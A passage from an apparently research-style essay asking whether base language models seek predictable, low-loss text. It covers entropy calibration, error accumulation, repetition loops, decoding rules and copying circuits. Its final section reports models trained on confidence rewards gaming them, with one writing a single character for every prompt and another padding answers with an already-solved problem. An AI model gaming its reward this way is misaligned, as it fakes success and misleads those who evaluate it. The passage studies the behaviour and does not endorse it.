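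Suppose a 1,000-token text contains a hundred such choices, and each easier continuation reduces the loss on later text by 2 bits. A model that always gave the easier continuation a probability of 55% would choose it about five more times than it should. This would reduce the total loss on the text it generates by 10 bits out of perhaps 3,000, and raise the loss on a human document of the same length by 0.7 bits. At 60%, the reduction would be 20 bits and the increase 2.9. A developer would hardly notice either increase in the training loss, but the generated text would also be less than 1% more predictable, so a bias of this size can't explain text that is obviously dull.

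Near-ties also don't explain why a model would favor the easier continuation. As porby argued, the later benefit would have to outweigh the pressure on the present prediction, and training on fixed text provides no later benefit. Any bias that remains is almost certainly due to too little training or capacity. Such errors could favor the harder continuation just as often, unless something about the network biases them all in the same direction. For example, a network that overrates common words would probably produce slightly more predictable text without taking the later text into account.

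This is still the easiest proposal to check in today's models, because it predicts that a small bias will appear at many separate points and will be larger where the text that follows is easier to predict.

### Portraying an AI that wants low loss

A base model can also write as an AI that seeks low loss because its training data describe one. *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs* describes a more unusual version, in which a model predicts text better by assuming that the text came from a language model trying to maximize its predictive accuracy. This assumption might help the model guess which kinds of text end up in training sets. The essay calls the idea speculative and leaves open how much the assumption would help and how capable a model would have to be to benefit. It still predicts that something of this sort will happen before language models can do anything like simulating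 physics.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a similar story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to treat its own recent text as the beginnings of a superintelligent AI. They reply that the model has little reason to adopt this idea unless the prompt suggests it, since people wrote the training text. They add that even then, the model would continue the story as a human author would, and human authors don't know how to write a working plan for taking over the world.

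The same limit applies to a fictional character who loves low loss. The model would make the character behave as writers imagine it would. That might mean long speeches about order, which needn't be easy to predict. The behavior should also disappear when the prompt describes a different character, whereas a drive in the model itself would remain.

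## Does the text a base model generates become easier to predict?

When a base model generates text with plain sampling, the text usually gets harder for the model to predict as it gets longer. A strong drive toward low loss would make it easier to predict. A few studies find that generated text becomes more predictable, or is more predictable than human text, but they used restricted sampling or tuned models. The measurements can't rule out a weak pull toward predictable text, because the errors that build up during generation could hide it.

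### Comparing a model's own text with human text

If a model sought low loss, the text it wrote would be easier for it to predict than the text people write. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study the difference between these two quantities:

calibration error = entropy of generation − loss on human text

A model is *entropy-calibrated* if the difference is zero, as it always is for a perfect predictor. A positive difference means that the model's own text is harder for it to predict than human text, and a negative difference means that it is easier.

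In the earlier two-token example, the honest model had a loss of 2.77 bits both on the documents and on its own samples, so its calibration error is zero. The model that steered toward the easy branch had a loss of 0.77 bits on its own samples and 3.85 bits on the documents, so its calibration error is −3.08 bits.

An experimenter can test whether the error grows by having the model continue the openings of human documents, as in the earlier test for a tendency, but averaging the surprisal separately at each position. For tokens the model sampled, this average is the entropy at that step. The experimenter needs the human text as a baseline because later tokens have more context, which can make them easier to predict even if the model isn't steering toward predictable text. In a loss-seeking model, entropy should fall below the loss on human text and keep falling as the effects of earlier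 choices add up.

### From GPT-2 to models with 72 billion parameters

Braverman, Chen and colleagues made this comparison for four models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). They let each model continue real text and measured its entropy at the 700th generated token, averaged over more than 500 continuations. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 23.7 on human text to 61.2 on its own text, which is a rise from 4.57 to 5.94 bits per token. The other three models rose by between 0.3 and 0.7 bits. For GPT-2, they used *New York Times* articles as the human text because OpenAI had not published the model's training or validation data.

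GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and larger models might not have the same problem. Cao and colleagues therefore tested 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each. Each model was given the first 128 tokens of the human text, along with the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one, and then generated up to 1,024 tokens.

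Loss on the human text stayed flat or fell slightly from the start of the continuation to the end. Entropy on the models' own text kept rising and ended well above that loss. This happened in all four model families and on all three datasets. Entropy rose about as fast in the large models as in the small ones for articles and stories, but more slowly in the large models for code.

Some texts went in the opposite direction from the average. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts written by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by their entropy and printed a few from each part of the range. Those in the middle had about 3.7 bits per token and read like ordinary encyclopedia prose. Those at the top had 7 to 11 bits and were incoherent, including one that was a jumble of symbols and fragments of web code. Those at the bottom were repetitive or copied from the training data. One was a list of storm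 names in roughly alphabetical order, and another was an entry on an episode of the television series *The Office*, with about 0.1 bits per token.

The low entropy of these two excerpts isn't evidence of loss-seeking. Wikipedia has many lists of storms, and a model that has memorized an article can predict the rest with little uncertainty once it has generated the beginning. A loss-seeking model would start such passages more often than people do, but a handful of excerpts is too few to tell whether this model does.

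### How errors accumulate

The usual explanation for rising entropy is *error accumulation*. Under teacher forcing, a model never has to continue from its own mistakes. In free-running generation, its mistakes become part of its input, and this unfamiliar text leads it to make more mistakes.

Braverman and colleagues give an extreme example of a tiny error with a large effect. Their hypothetical model predicts perfectly, except that at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. This flaw raises its loss on human text by only about 0.0014 bits per token. But by the thousandth token of text it generates itself, there is a 63% chance that it has switched.

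They also prove a limit on how far entropy can drift. Suppose a model's average error D on human text is ε per token. Over t tokens, the total divergence between the model's texts and human texts is then εt, and a standard inequality limits the difference in any bounded average to a multiple of the square root of that total. As Cao and colleagues summarize the result, entropy at step t can differ from the loss on human text by up to about

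ε + √(εt)

leaving out constants. A text four times as long can therefore drift about twice as far. Even this is a weak guarantee for long texts. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates the full bound and likewise concludes that, in the worst case, low loss gives little control over what a model generates. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the bound tells us nothing unless the model is within about 0.0007 bits per token of perfect prediction.

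The bound also doesn't determine whether errors make text more or less predictable. Cao and colleagues explain the rise in entropy with a simple model of rare tokens. Log loss heavily penalizes a network for giving almost no probability to a token that then appears, so the network has to spread some probability over many rare tokens. When it samples one of these, it has to continue from a context it has learned little about.

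In their simplified version, a model counts the tokens in its training data and generates text by drawing from them. If it draws a token that it saw only once in training, it "derails" and writes high-entropy text from then on. Let r be the chance of drawing such a token at each step, and C the extra entropy after derailing. The expected entropy at step t is then roughly

H_t ≈ H_0 + r × t × C

as long as r × t is small. If r is 1 in 1,000 and C is 5 bits, for example, entropy will have risen by about half a bit after 100 tokens.

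More training data lowers r, but how quickly depends on how common rare tokens are. In many kinds of text, the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^s for some number s. With m training tokens, r is then proportional to m^(1/s − 1). When s is close to 1, as it usually is for prose, r hardly falls at all, because a larger dataset always brings in new rare tokens. Cao and colleagues compared the exponents this formula predicts with the ones they measured:

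| | Wikipedia articles | Stories | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of s in the data | 0.92 | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.09 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| Measured, Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

The measured exponents describe how calibration error changes with the number of parameters, while the prediction concerns the amount of data. Comparing them assumes that developers increase parameters and data in proportion. With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. With −0.33, it would take about a thousand times as much. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers finish training on cleaner and less varied text, but most developers don't publish these details.

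Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to confirm the rare-token explanation. But they measured the slow improvement on prose directly. At an exponent of −0.13, a model ten times larger would have only about 26% less calibration error. If that trend continues, even much larger base models will write prose that gets harder for them to predict.

### Tuned models and lower temperatures

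People who use chatbots rarely see text become incoherent like this, partly because most programs adjust the model's probabilities before sampling, often by lowering the *temperature* τ. Each token's probability is raised to the power 1/τ, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With τ below 1, probable tokens become more probable and rare ones rarer. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95. Lower temperatures reduced entropy, and the temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was similar for models of different sizes. But lower temperatures also raised the loss on human text, because the adjusted model gave too little probability to the less common things people write.

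Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, had a similar effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, lowering entropy and raising loss on human text. In Qwen2.5 both changes were greater in larger models, and the largest tuned models had entropy below their loss on human text. The base versions of those models drift toward less predictable text, so testing only the tuned versions could easily mislead someone about language models in general. In Llama 3, tuning seemed to increase the calibration error, but Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with the tokenizer settings, so that result is hard to interpret. Tuning can reward a model for what it writes, so its effect on entropy is separate from any effect of prediction training.

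### A repair that favors predictable continuations

Lower temperatures and tuning both reduce entropy at the cost of worse predictions of human text. Cao and colleagues prove that, in principle, a model can avoid this trade-off by taking into account how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each possible next token. Write q for the probability that the original model gives a token, and F for the expected entropy of everything that would follow it. The adjusted probability is proportional to

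q^(1+λ) × 2^(−λF)

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. At λ = 0 nothing changes. When λ is positive, the model favors tokens that were already probable and tokens that lead to more predictable text.

In the two-token example, λ = 0.1 lowers the probability of A, the harder branch, from 60% to 56%, and λ = 1 lowers it to 22%. Cao and colleagues also derive the formula from reinforcement learning. They reward a new model for each text it generates, and the reward is the log probability that the original model gives the text, which is minus the text's total loss. A penalty keeps the new model close to the original. The result is almost exactly the adjustment that a model seeking low loss would make on its own.

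The difference is that this procedure chooses the λ that best predicts human text, which could be negative. If 60% of documents start with A and the original model gives A 70%, the best value is about 0.36, which brings A back down to 60%. If the original model gives A only 50%, it already gives the easy branch too much probability, and the best value is about −0.19. If it gives A exactly 60%, the best value is zero. The procedure therefore adds a preference for predictable text only as far as the human data support it.

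The procedure works backward from the last token of the text. At each step, it fits λ on human documents, then has the adjusted model write many continuations to estimate F, and trains a separate predictor of F for each possible token. If these predictions are accurate, as the theorem assumes, the adjusted model's entropy will be close to its loss on human text, and that loss will be no higher than the original model's. Nobody could run this on a real language model, because with 100,000 possible tokens and texts of 1,024 tokens, it would need about 100 million separate predictors.

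Braverman and colleagues tested a version that needs less computation and looks only one token further ahead. They applied it to an LSTM, an older type of network, that they had trained on news text. They fitted the strength of the adjustment only to predict human text better, and this lowered the perplexity of the network's long generations by almost 20 points. Predicting human text better therefore meant favoring tokens that make the next one easier to predict, more than the network already did. If the network had been loss-seeking over that one-token distance, the fit would have weakened this preference instead.

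Favoring easy continuations can improve predictions of fixed text, even though training on fixed text gives no reward for making later text easier. The improvement comes entirely from predicting the present token better. People seldom write a word that makes the rest of their text incoherent, so if a token would leave the model very uncertain about what follows, that is a clue that a person wouldn't have written it. Prediction training could therefore reward a network for estimating how predictable each continuation would be, and for using that estimate as far as the data support it. Such a network would already have much of the machinery for loss-seeking. But since entropy rises in plain base models, they seem to use this clue too little.

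### Studies that found more predictable text

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) report in *LLM Probability Concentration* that a model's predictions usually become more certain as it generates text, which seems to contradict Cao and colleagues. They tested base and tuned Llama models and found similar results in two other families. At each step they kept only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%, and the entropy over those tokens usually fell as the text got longer. When they replaced the beginning of the context with random tokens, entropy jumped and then fell again as the model continued. They call the fall "self-narrowing" and attribute it to the growing amount of the model's own text in its context, but they don't claim to know the mechanism.

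Discarding the rare tokens changes both the text and the measurement. Suppose four tokens share 90% of the probability equally and 10,000 rare tokens share the other 10% equally. The full distribution has an entropy of 3.6 bits, and discarding the rare tokens lowers it to 2. Plain sampling would also draw a rare token about once every ten steps, and in Cao and colleagues' explanation, these tokens derail the model. The cutoff removes them, so errors have much less chance to raise entropy, and any tendency to become more certain is easier to see.

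Falling entropy under a cutoff isn't evidence of loss-seeking, because any good predictor becomes less uncertain as a text's subject and style become clear. A good predictor would also recover after a burst of random tokens. To test for a tendency toward predictable text, an experimenter would have to apply the same cutoff to human documents and check whether entropy falls further on the model's own text.

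Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, also found falling entropy in base versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They had each model write 100 texts for each of 100 prompts in each of four tasks (mathematics, coding, sentence completion and storytelling), drawing only from the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Longer texts had lower average entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations of base model and task, but the correlations between length and entropy were mostly weak, ranging from −0.41 to 0.06. The results were similar when they estimated entropy over 5,000 tokens instead of 100, so the narrow cutoff may not fully explain the decline.

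The texts also differed in length, so at each position Cheng and colleagues could average entropy only over those that hadn't ended yet. Suppose half of a model's stories have a steady entropy of 4 bits per token and stop at token 200, while the other half have a steady 2 bits and continue to token 1,000. The average falls from 3 bits to 2 after token 200, even though no story became more predictable. Something like this probably happens in practice, since a model stuck in a loop tends to keep writing.

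In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) found that text by language models had lower entropy than human writing and speech. The models' text had about 0.57 to 0.62 bits per word, compared with 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for transcribed speech. But none of the 18 models, which Scharringhausen accessed through online services, is listed as a base model, and several have "Instruct" in their names. The models wrote essays on request, mostly with default settings, although Scharringhausen varied the temperature.

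Scharringhausen's study also measured a different kind of entropy from Cao and colleagues, who used the probabilities that each model gave to its own tokens. Scharringhausen pooled the finished essays, counted how often sequences of up to six symbols occurred, and extrapolated to sequences of unlimited length. This measures how repetitive the whole collection is, not how uncertain a model was while writing or whether its text became easier to predict along the way.

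The collection was bound to be repetitive because the prompts asked for essays about 201 countries, their capitals, 251 European apples and several hundred animals, among other things, while the human text came from many genres. A person who wrote 251 essays about apples would also repeat many phrases. The estimates are doubtful too. Scharringhausen warns that the samples were too small for the longer sequences, and at the highest temperature the estimated entropy rate was negative for both groups of models, which is impossible. The study may be evidence of how alike chatbot essays are, but it has almost no bearing on whether base models seek low loss.

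### Could a weak pull be hidden?

Rising entropy rules out a strong overall pull toward easy text under plain sampling, since such a pull would have made entropy fall. But a weaker pull could go unnoticed, because the calibration error is the sum of separate effects. If error accumulation alone would raise entropy by 1 bit per token and a pull toward easy text lowered it by 0.2, an experimenter would see a rise of 0.8 bits and could not detect the pull.

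Some pulls toward easier text would be far too small to notice. In the earlier example of near-ties, a model that slightly favored the easier of two equally likely continuations saved 10 to 20 bits over 1,000 tokens. That is 0.01 to 0.02 bits per token, while GPT-2's entropy rose by about 1.4 bits per token.

A pull that took the distant future into account would be much easier to detect, because avoiding derailment would be one of the best ways to lower later loss. Suppose a rare token would add 5 bits to each of the next 500 tokens, or 2,500 bits. Under the adjustment formula, even a strength of λ = 0.01 would make the model about 30 million times less likely to write that token, so derailment would almost never happen. Base models keep derailing, which is evidence against even a weak pull of this kind, as long as the model can predict which tokens will derail it.

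The model may not be able to determine this, since it has learned the least about these tokens. A pull of the same strength that covered only the next five tokens would also have little effect. It would make the rare token only about 16% less likely, and entropy would still rise.

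## Do repetitive loops show that a model seeks predictable text?

Repetitive loops are poor evidence that a model seeks predictable text. Most appear when the user has chosen a rule for choosing tokens that searches for probable text. Once a sentence has repeated several times, another repetition is often the correct prediction. A model that seeks low loss would start loops more often than people do, but the one study that allows a rough comparison found no sign of this in GPT-2 under plain sampling.

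Still, loops look just like what a drive toward low loss would produce. In one example from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), GPT-2 continues a news story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over, with almost no loss on the repeated text.

### Rules that search for probable text

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step. Suppose a model correctly gives heads a 60% probability on every toss of a bent coin. Greedy decoding then produces "heads" forever, although the coin would land heads a hundred times in a row only about once in 10²² attempts. Since the model's probabilities are correct, the loop comes entirely from the decoding rule.

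*Beam search* looks for a whole text with high probability by extending several partial texts at once and keeping only the most probable. In the earlier two-token example, greedy decoding picks A, which starts 60% of documents, and then one of the eight tokens that can follow it, so its text has a probability of 7.5%. A beam search that keeps two partial texts finds that B and its certain successor have a probability of 40%, so it writes B every time. A model that sought low loss would also write B every time, but this model still gives A a probability of 60%, matching the documents, so the preference for B comes entirely from the search program.

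Holtzman and colleagues compared such rules on GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters. The model generated 5,000 continuations of web document openings under each rule, up to a length of 200 tokens. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times.

| Source of the text | Loss in bits per token | Passages ending in a loop |
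|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 3.63 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 0.58 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 0.57 | 28.94% |
| 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 1.80 | 8.86% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 3.36 | 0.66% |
| Plain sampling | 4.51 | 0.22% |

Every row but the first used the same model, so the rule accounts for the whole range from 0.22% to 73.66%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is never the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious.

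Greedy decoding has the same effect on other base models. In *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025), Pythia models used greedy decoding to continue the openings of 16,000 human sentences, and 82% of the continuations fell into loops.

### Why repetition reinforces itself

The coin example doesn't explain why the loss falls as a loop goes on. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this fall in a 750-million-parameter model they had trained only on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the same sentence up to a hundred times in a row and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were initially probable, which are the kind that greedy decoding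 produces. Even strings of random tokens became more probable when repeated.

A faithful predictor should behave like this to some extent. If ten random tokens start to recur in the same order, copying is a much better explanation than coincidence. A sentence that has appeared five times in a row probably comes from a song, a computer log or a spam page, where it is likely to appear again.

An experiment by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, makes it possible to calculate the effect. They trained small transformers on random walks through a branching graph. At each point, the walker moves toward a goal with probability 0.7 or returns to the start with probability 0.3. In one version, one training example in a thousand was instead a walk that went back and forth between the start and the first junction forever. An ordinary walk makes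 that round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a looping walk makes it with probability 1. After k round trips, the odds that the walk is a looping one are

(0.001 / 0.999) × (1 / 0.21)^k

This gives a probability of about 10% after three round trips, 71% after five and 92% after six. A perfect predictor would therefore come to assign a probability near 1 to another return, although it would very rarely start such a loop. The trained networks' probability of returning also rose toward 1 as a loop continued. In networks trained on data without looping walks, it stayed roughly constant.

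Real training data also affect how much a model repeats. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), researchers trained GPT-2 models on text with different amounts of repetition, and the models' repetition closely followed that of their data.

Some of the copying does go beyond what the data warrant. Consecutive repeats make up only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, yet as a sentence repeated, their model gave very high probability to further repeats. It had probably learned to copy from names and set phrases, which do recur, and extended this to whole sentences. Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on artificial loops, penalising it for giving the repeated tokens high probability. It looped much less and predicted human text no worse, so such a strong tendency to continue loops was not necessary for low loss on human text. Ordinary training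 had done little to correct the tendency because ten copies of one sentence almost never occur in Wikipedia.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports another possible sign of excessive copying. When a transformer read human text, its predicted next word was among the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word was among them only 49% of the time. But as with the bent coin, even a perfect model's best guesses can be more repetitive than the text it predicts.

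### The circuits that copy

Researchers usually attribute this copying to *induction heads*. Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads, which fetch different information from earlier positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the circuit with the sequence ABCAB. A head in an earlier layer stores, at the position of C, that B came just before it. When B appears again, the induction head uses this information to find C and make it more probable as the next token. Small networks acquire induction heads abruptly during training and at the same time get much better at using patterns in their input. In larger networks the mechanism is more complicated.

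The circuit as described copies C because C followed B before, without estimating how predictable the text after C will be. Seeking predictable text would require a model to compare the future loss of its options, but a model can get stuck in a loop without doing so.

Other parts of the network strengthen the copying. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and others in the top layers make the model more likely to continue it, often by amplifying the signal from induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that models also need this pattern-matching to learn a task from examples in the prompt, so removing these neurons and heads might impair that ability.

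The mechanism that starts a loop may differ from the copying that seems to sustain it. Mahaut and Franzon compared two kinds of prompt that led Pythia to write identical loops. One was an ordinary human sentence, and the other already contained the repeated phrase twice. Two attention heads supported the loop in both cases, but after the ordinary sentences they became fully active only once the model had produced a couple of copies. Many heads also contributed a little to the loop after the ordinary sentences, and none strongly counteracted it. Mahaut and Franzon kept only prompts that led to loops under greedy decoding, so their results may not apply to the rare loops that begin under plain sampling.

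### What starts a loop

Uncertainty about how to continue is one likely cause. In the experiment with walks, the first junction had five branches, and the networks had difficulty learning which one led to the goal. In the training data, 30% of the moves from this junction returned to the start. A network that can't tell the branches apart predicts best by giving the return 30% and dividing the other 70% equally, with 14% for each branch. The return is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. Under plain sampling, the network would return in 30% of cases, as often as in the training data. A network can therefore loop forever under greedy decoding without giving the loop more probability than the data warrant.

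Pipis and colleagues found that in some settings, such as early in training or when a network had too little capacity, the networks overestimated the probability of returning. These networks would loop too often even under plain sampling. But returning was also the easier action to learn, which explains the overestimate more simply than a preference for the predictable text that followed.

The same explanation fits larger models. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a tuned reasoning model, looped in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems under greedy decoding. Its teacher, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, it would have looped no more often than the teacher.

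Damaging a model also makes it loop more. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues removed parts of a Llama model and then trained it again to recover its abilities. Under greedy decoding, the share of repetitive passages rose from 26.6% to about 63%. Since removing parts of a network harms its predictions, the increase is more likely due to worse predictions than to a stronger drive.

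If loops came from a drive toward low loss, we might expect stronger base models to loop more, because they could better predict where their choices lead. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *From Loops to Oops*. Using greedy decoding, they asked models for lists of 25 answers to questions that had at most 15. Smaller Pythia models mostly repeated earlier answers, while larger or longer-trained ones more often made up new answers. A made-up answer is usually harder to predict than a copy of an earlier line, so the stronger models produced the most predictable text less often.

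Training for low loss also doesn't always produce a model that stays where prediction is easy. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 models from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token given only the last two. Two of the model families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, are transformers trained on the same collection of text. Most of the models tested from both families tended to arrive at the newline token, but Pythia then produced newlines forever while GPT-Neo moved on to other tokens. Something other than the text and the training objective must account for the difference. The test is artificial, and in a related experiment the effect disappeared in four of six models when they were given 16 tokens of context.

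### Getting stuck

Even a rare accident can fill a page if the model has trouble leaving the loop. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculate how long loops last. If Q_j is the probability of completing the j-th further copy, then

P(at least m more copies) = Q_1 × Q_2 × … × Q_m

Under plain sampling, a model in a repetitive loop has some chance of leaving it at every token. If the model is repeating a 20-token sentence and each token has a probability of 99.75%, it completes another copy with probability 0.95 and writes about 20 more copies on average before it leaves the loop.

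*Top-p sampling*, the kind of cutoff that Yang and colleagues used, can remove that chance of leaving a loop. With the cutoff at 90%, a token with a probability of at least 90% becomes the only one the model can produce. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short texts up to 200 times in the input of eleven tuned models. By the end, 71 to 100% of the loops, depending on the model, were impossible to leave under top-p sampling, while plain sampling always left some chance of leaving. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports a similar effect in GPT-2 Large. Given repetitive prompts, the model continued the repetition 47% of the time under top-p sampling and 23% under a gentler cutoff.

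### Entering a loop

The number of long loops is therefore a bad measure of how often a model starts them. Lee and colleagues separate the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it at each step. If two models each enter a loop in 1% of passages, but one continues with probability 0.5 after each copy and the other with probability 0.95, the second will produce about 600 times as many loops with at least ten further copies.

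Lee and colleagues also found that loops depend heavily on the first few tokens. They replaced the first two tokens of each loop with other probable ones and let the undamaged Llama model continue. With top-p sampling, the share of repetitive passages fell from 5.9% to 0.7%. Some of this drop would have happened without the replacements, since a fresh random continuation often avoids the loop. They don't report how often people loop, so the result can't show whether the model does so more than people do.

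Holtzman and colleagues' figures come closest to such a comparison. Under plain sampling, 11 of GPT-2's 5,000 passages ended in a loop (0.22%), compared with about 14 of the human ones (0.28%). With counts this small, GPT-2 could plausibly loop anywhere from about a third as often as people to 1.7 times as often. The figures rule out the behaviour in the earlier ghost story example, where the model started a refrain half the time, but they don't rule out GPT-2 looping slightly more often than people. The count also misses loops that the model left before the passage ended.

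Newer figures for plain sampling come from tuned models. Chen and Wang asked two of them for lists, tables and other structured text, sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff. Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the length limit in 24 of 360 outputs, and Llama-3.1-8B in none. Structured text is repetitive by nature, and tuning may have changed how often these models loop.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often large base models enter loops under plain sampling, compared with human text of the same kind. The models seem unlikely to do so often, since the entropy of their text rises with length. If people end about 0.28% of passages in a loop and a model's rate is 20% higher, an experimenter would need roughly 150,000 passages from each to detect the difference reliably. Even then, the difference might come from overgeneralised copying or from alternatives that the model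 had learned badly.

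## What happens when a model is rewarded for predictable output?

When training rewards predictable output, models learn to produce it, sometimes within a few updates. Some learn useful habits, such as explaining their reasoning before they answer, while others end up writing one character over and over. Base models under plain sampling don't behave this extremely.

### Agents that keep their surroundings familiar

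An early example comes from video games and simulated robots. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, used reinforcement learning to train agents whose only reward was for reaching familiar situations. As an agent acts, a simple statistical model keeps track of the states it has met so far in that episode. The reward for reaching a new state s is

r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the statistical model gave to s. This is minus the state's surprisal. Unlike a base model's predictions during training, the agent's actions affect what comes next, and reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it.

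Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, the agent learned to play almost perfectly, because clearing rows keeps the board looking the same. It did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. In levels based on the game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents that sought novelty filled the Tetris board with new patterns and, in the robot simulation, jumped off the cliff.

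Some agents also learned behavior that increased surprise at first but reduced it later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the doors to a safe room moved between episodes, so looking for them exposed the agent to unfamiliar states. Agents trained with an added bonus for exploration learned to search for the doors anyway.

How an agent rewarded for predictability behaves depends on its surroundings. Where little happens unless the agent acts, it can avoid surprise by doing almost nothing. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected their method to do badly on most Atari games. A language model generating text alone is in a similar position, because nobody else adds anything unpredictable. The easiest way for it to get low loss is to repeat itself, which takes no skill.

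A small reward of this kind can also affect a system whose main goal is different. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added one with a weight of 0.12 to the reward of a system that sets energy prices, and energy use in the simulation became steadier.

### Language models rewarded for confidence

In 2025, several groups gave language models similar rewards, hoping to improve their reasoning without supplying correct answers. They assumed that a capable model is more often right when it is confident. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tried two rewards for a generated answer y:

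r₁(y) = Σ_t log q(y_t | y_<t)

r₂(y) = −Σ_t H(q(· | y_<t))

The reward r₁ is the negative of the answer's total loss. Training on it follows the gradient term that is missing when the model trains on fixed text, so an early token can become more likely because the text after it is easy to predict. The reward r₂ replaces the surprisal of each sampled token with the entropy of the model's prediction at that step.

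They also lowered entropy directly. In this method, the program samples an answer, treats it as fixed, and adjusts the weights to make every next-token prediction in it more certain. This does not reward an early token for leading to text that is easy to predict.

In the earlier two-token example, the honest model gives A a probability of 60%. A is followed by one of eight equally likely second tokens, while B is followed by a certain one. Both rewards push the model toward B. The direct method, by contrast, treats the first token separately and makes A, the more probable option, even more probable. If the eight second tokens stayed equally likely, the model would end with a loss of 3 bits per document on its own text, up from 2.77. In practice, the method would also magnify any small differences in probability among those eight tokens.

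Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained mainly for mathematics, initially averaged 24.9% on five mathematics benchmarks. Its average rose to 40.2% with the direct method, 41.6% with r₁ and 42.9% with r₂. Two standard reinforcement learning methods that used correct answers reached 42.1% and 43.9%. The direct method produced most of the improvement without rewarding the model for steering toward easily predicted text, so most of the gain probably came from strengthening the model's existing preferences.

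*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* supports this interpretation. It reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten updates, which is very little training for learning new mathematics. The updates mainly shifted probability toward tokens that were already likely.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a different measure of confidence, called *self-certainty*:

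u(y) = (1/T) × Σ_t D(U ‖ q(· | y_<t))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is high when the model's predictions are far from uniform. It is especially sensitive to how little probability the model gives unlikely tokens.

Zhao and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with this reward. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when it was trained with correct answers. Its score on programming problems, which were not part of the training, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, whereas it scored 8.5% after training with correct answers. They used greedy decoding for every test, so the gains can't simply come from less random sampling.

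The models also began to explain their reasoning before writing code. A good explanation makes the code that follows more predictable, so this may be a useful form of steering. Not all of the improvement reflects better reasoning, though. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B solved almost none of the problems in one test of school mathematics, largely because it wrote repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts. After training, it solved 71%, probably because it had learned to use abilities it already had.

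A reward can also favour predictable meaning without favouring predictable wording. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* describes a method that groups a model's answers by meaning and rewards the model for low entropy over the groups. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of mathematics tests from 33.7% to 51.6%.

### How confidence rewards go wrong

The details of a reward determine which kind of easy text a model finds. Zhao and colleagues compared several:

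| Reward | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Total log probability | Answers rapidly became shorter |
| Average log probability per token | Answers became too long and training became unstable |
| Minus average entropy, 1.5-billion-parameter model | The model wrote the same character for every prompt |
| Minus average entropy, 3-billion-parameter model | Accuracy rose, then steadily declined |
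| Self-certainty, scored by a frozen copy of the base model | The model added a solved problem to its answers, and accuracy collapsed |
| Self-certainty, scored by the model being trained | Accuracy rose and stayed stable |

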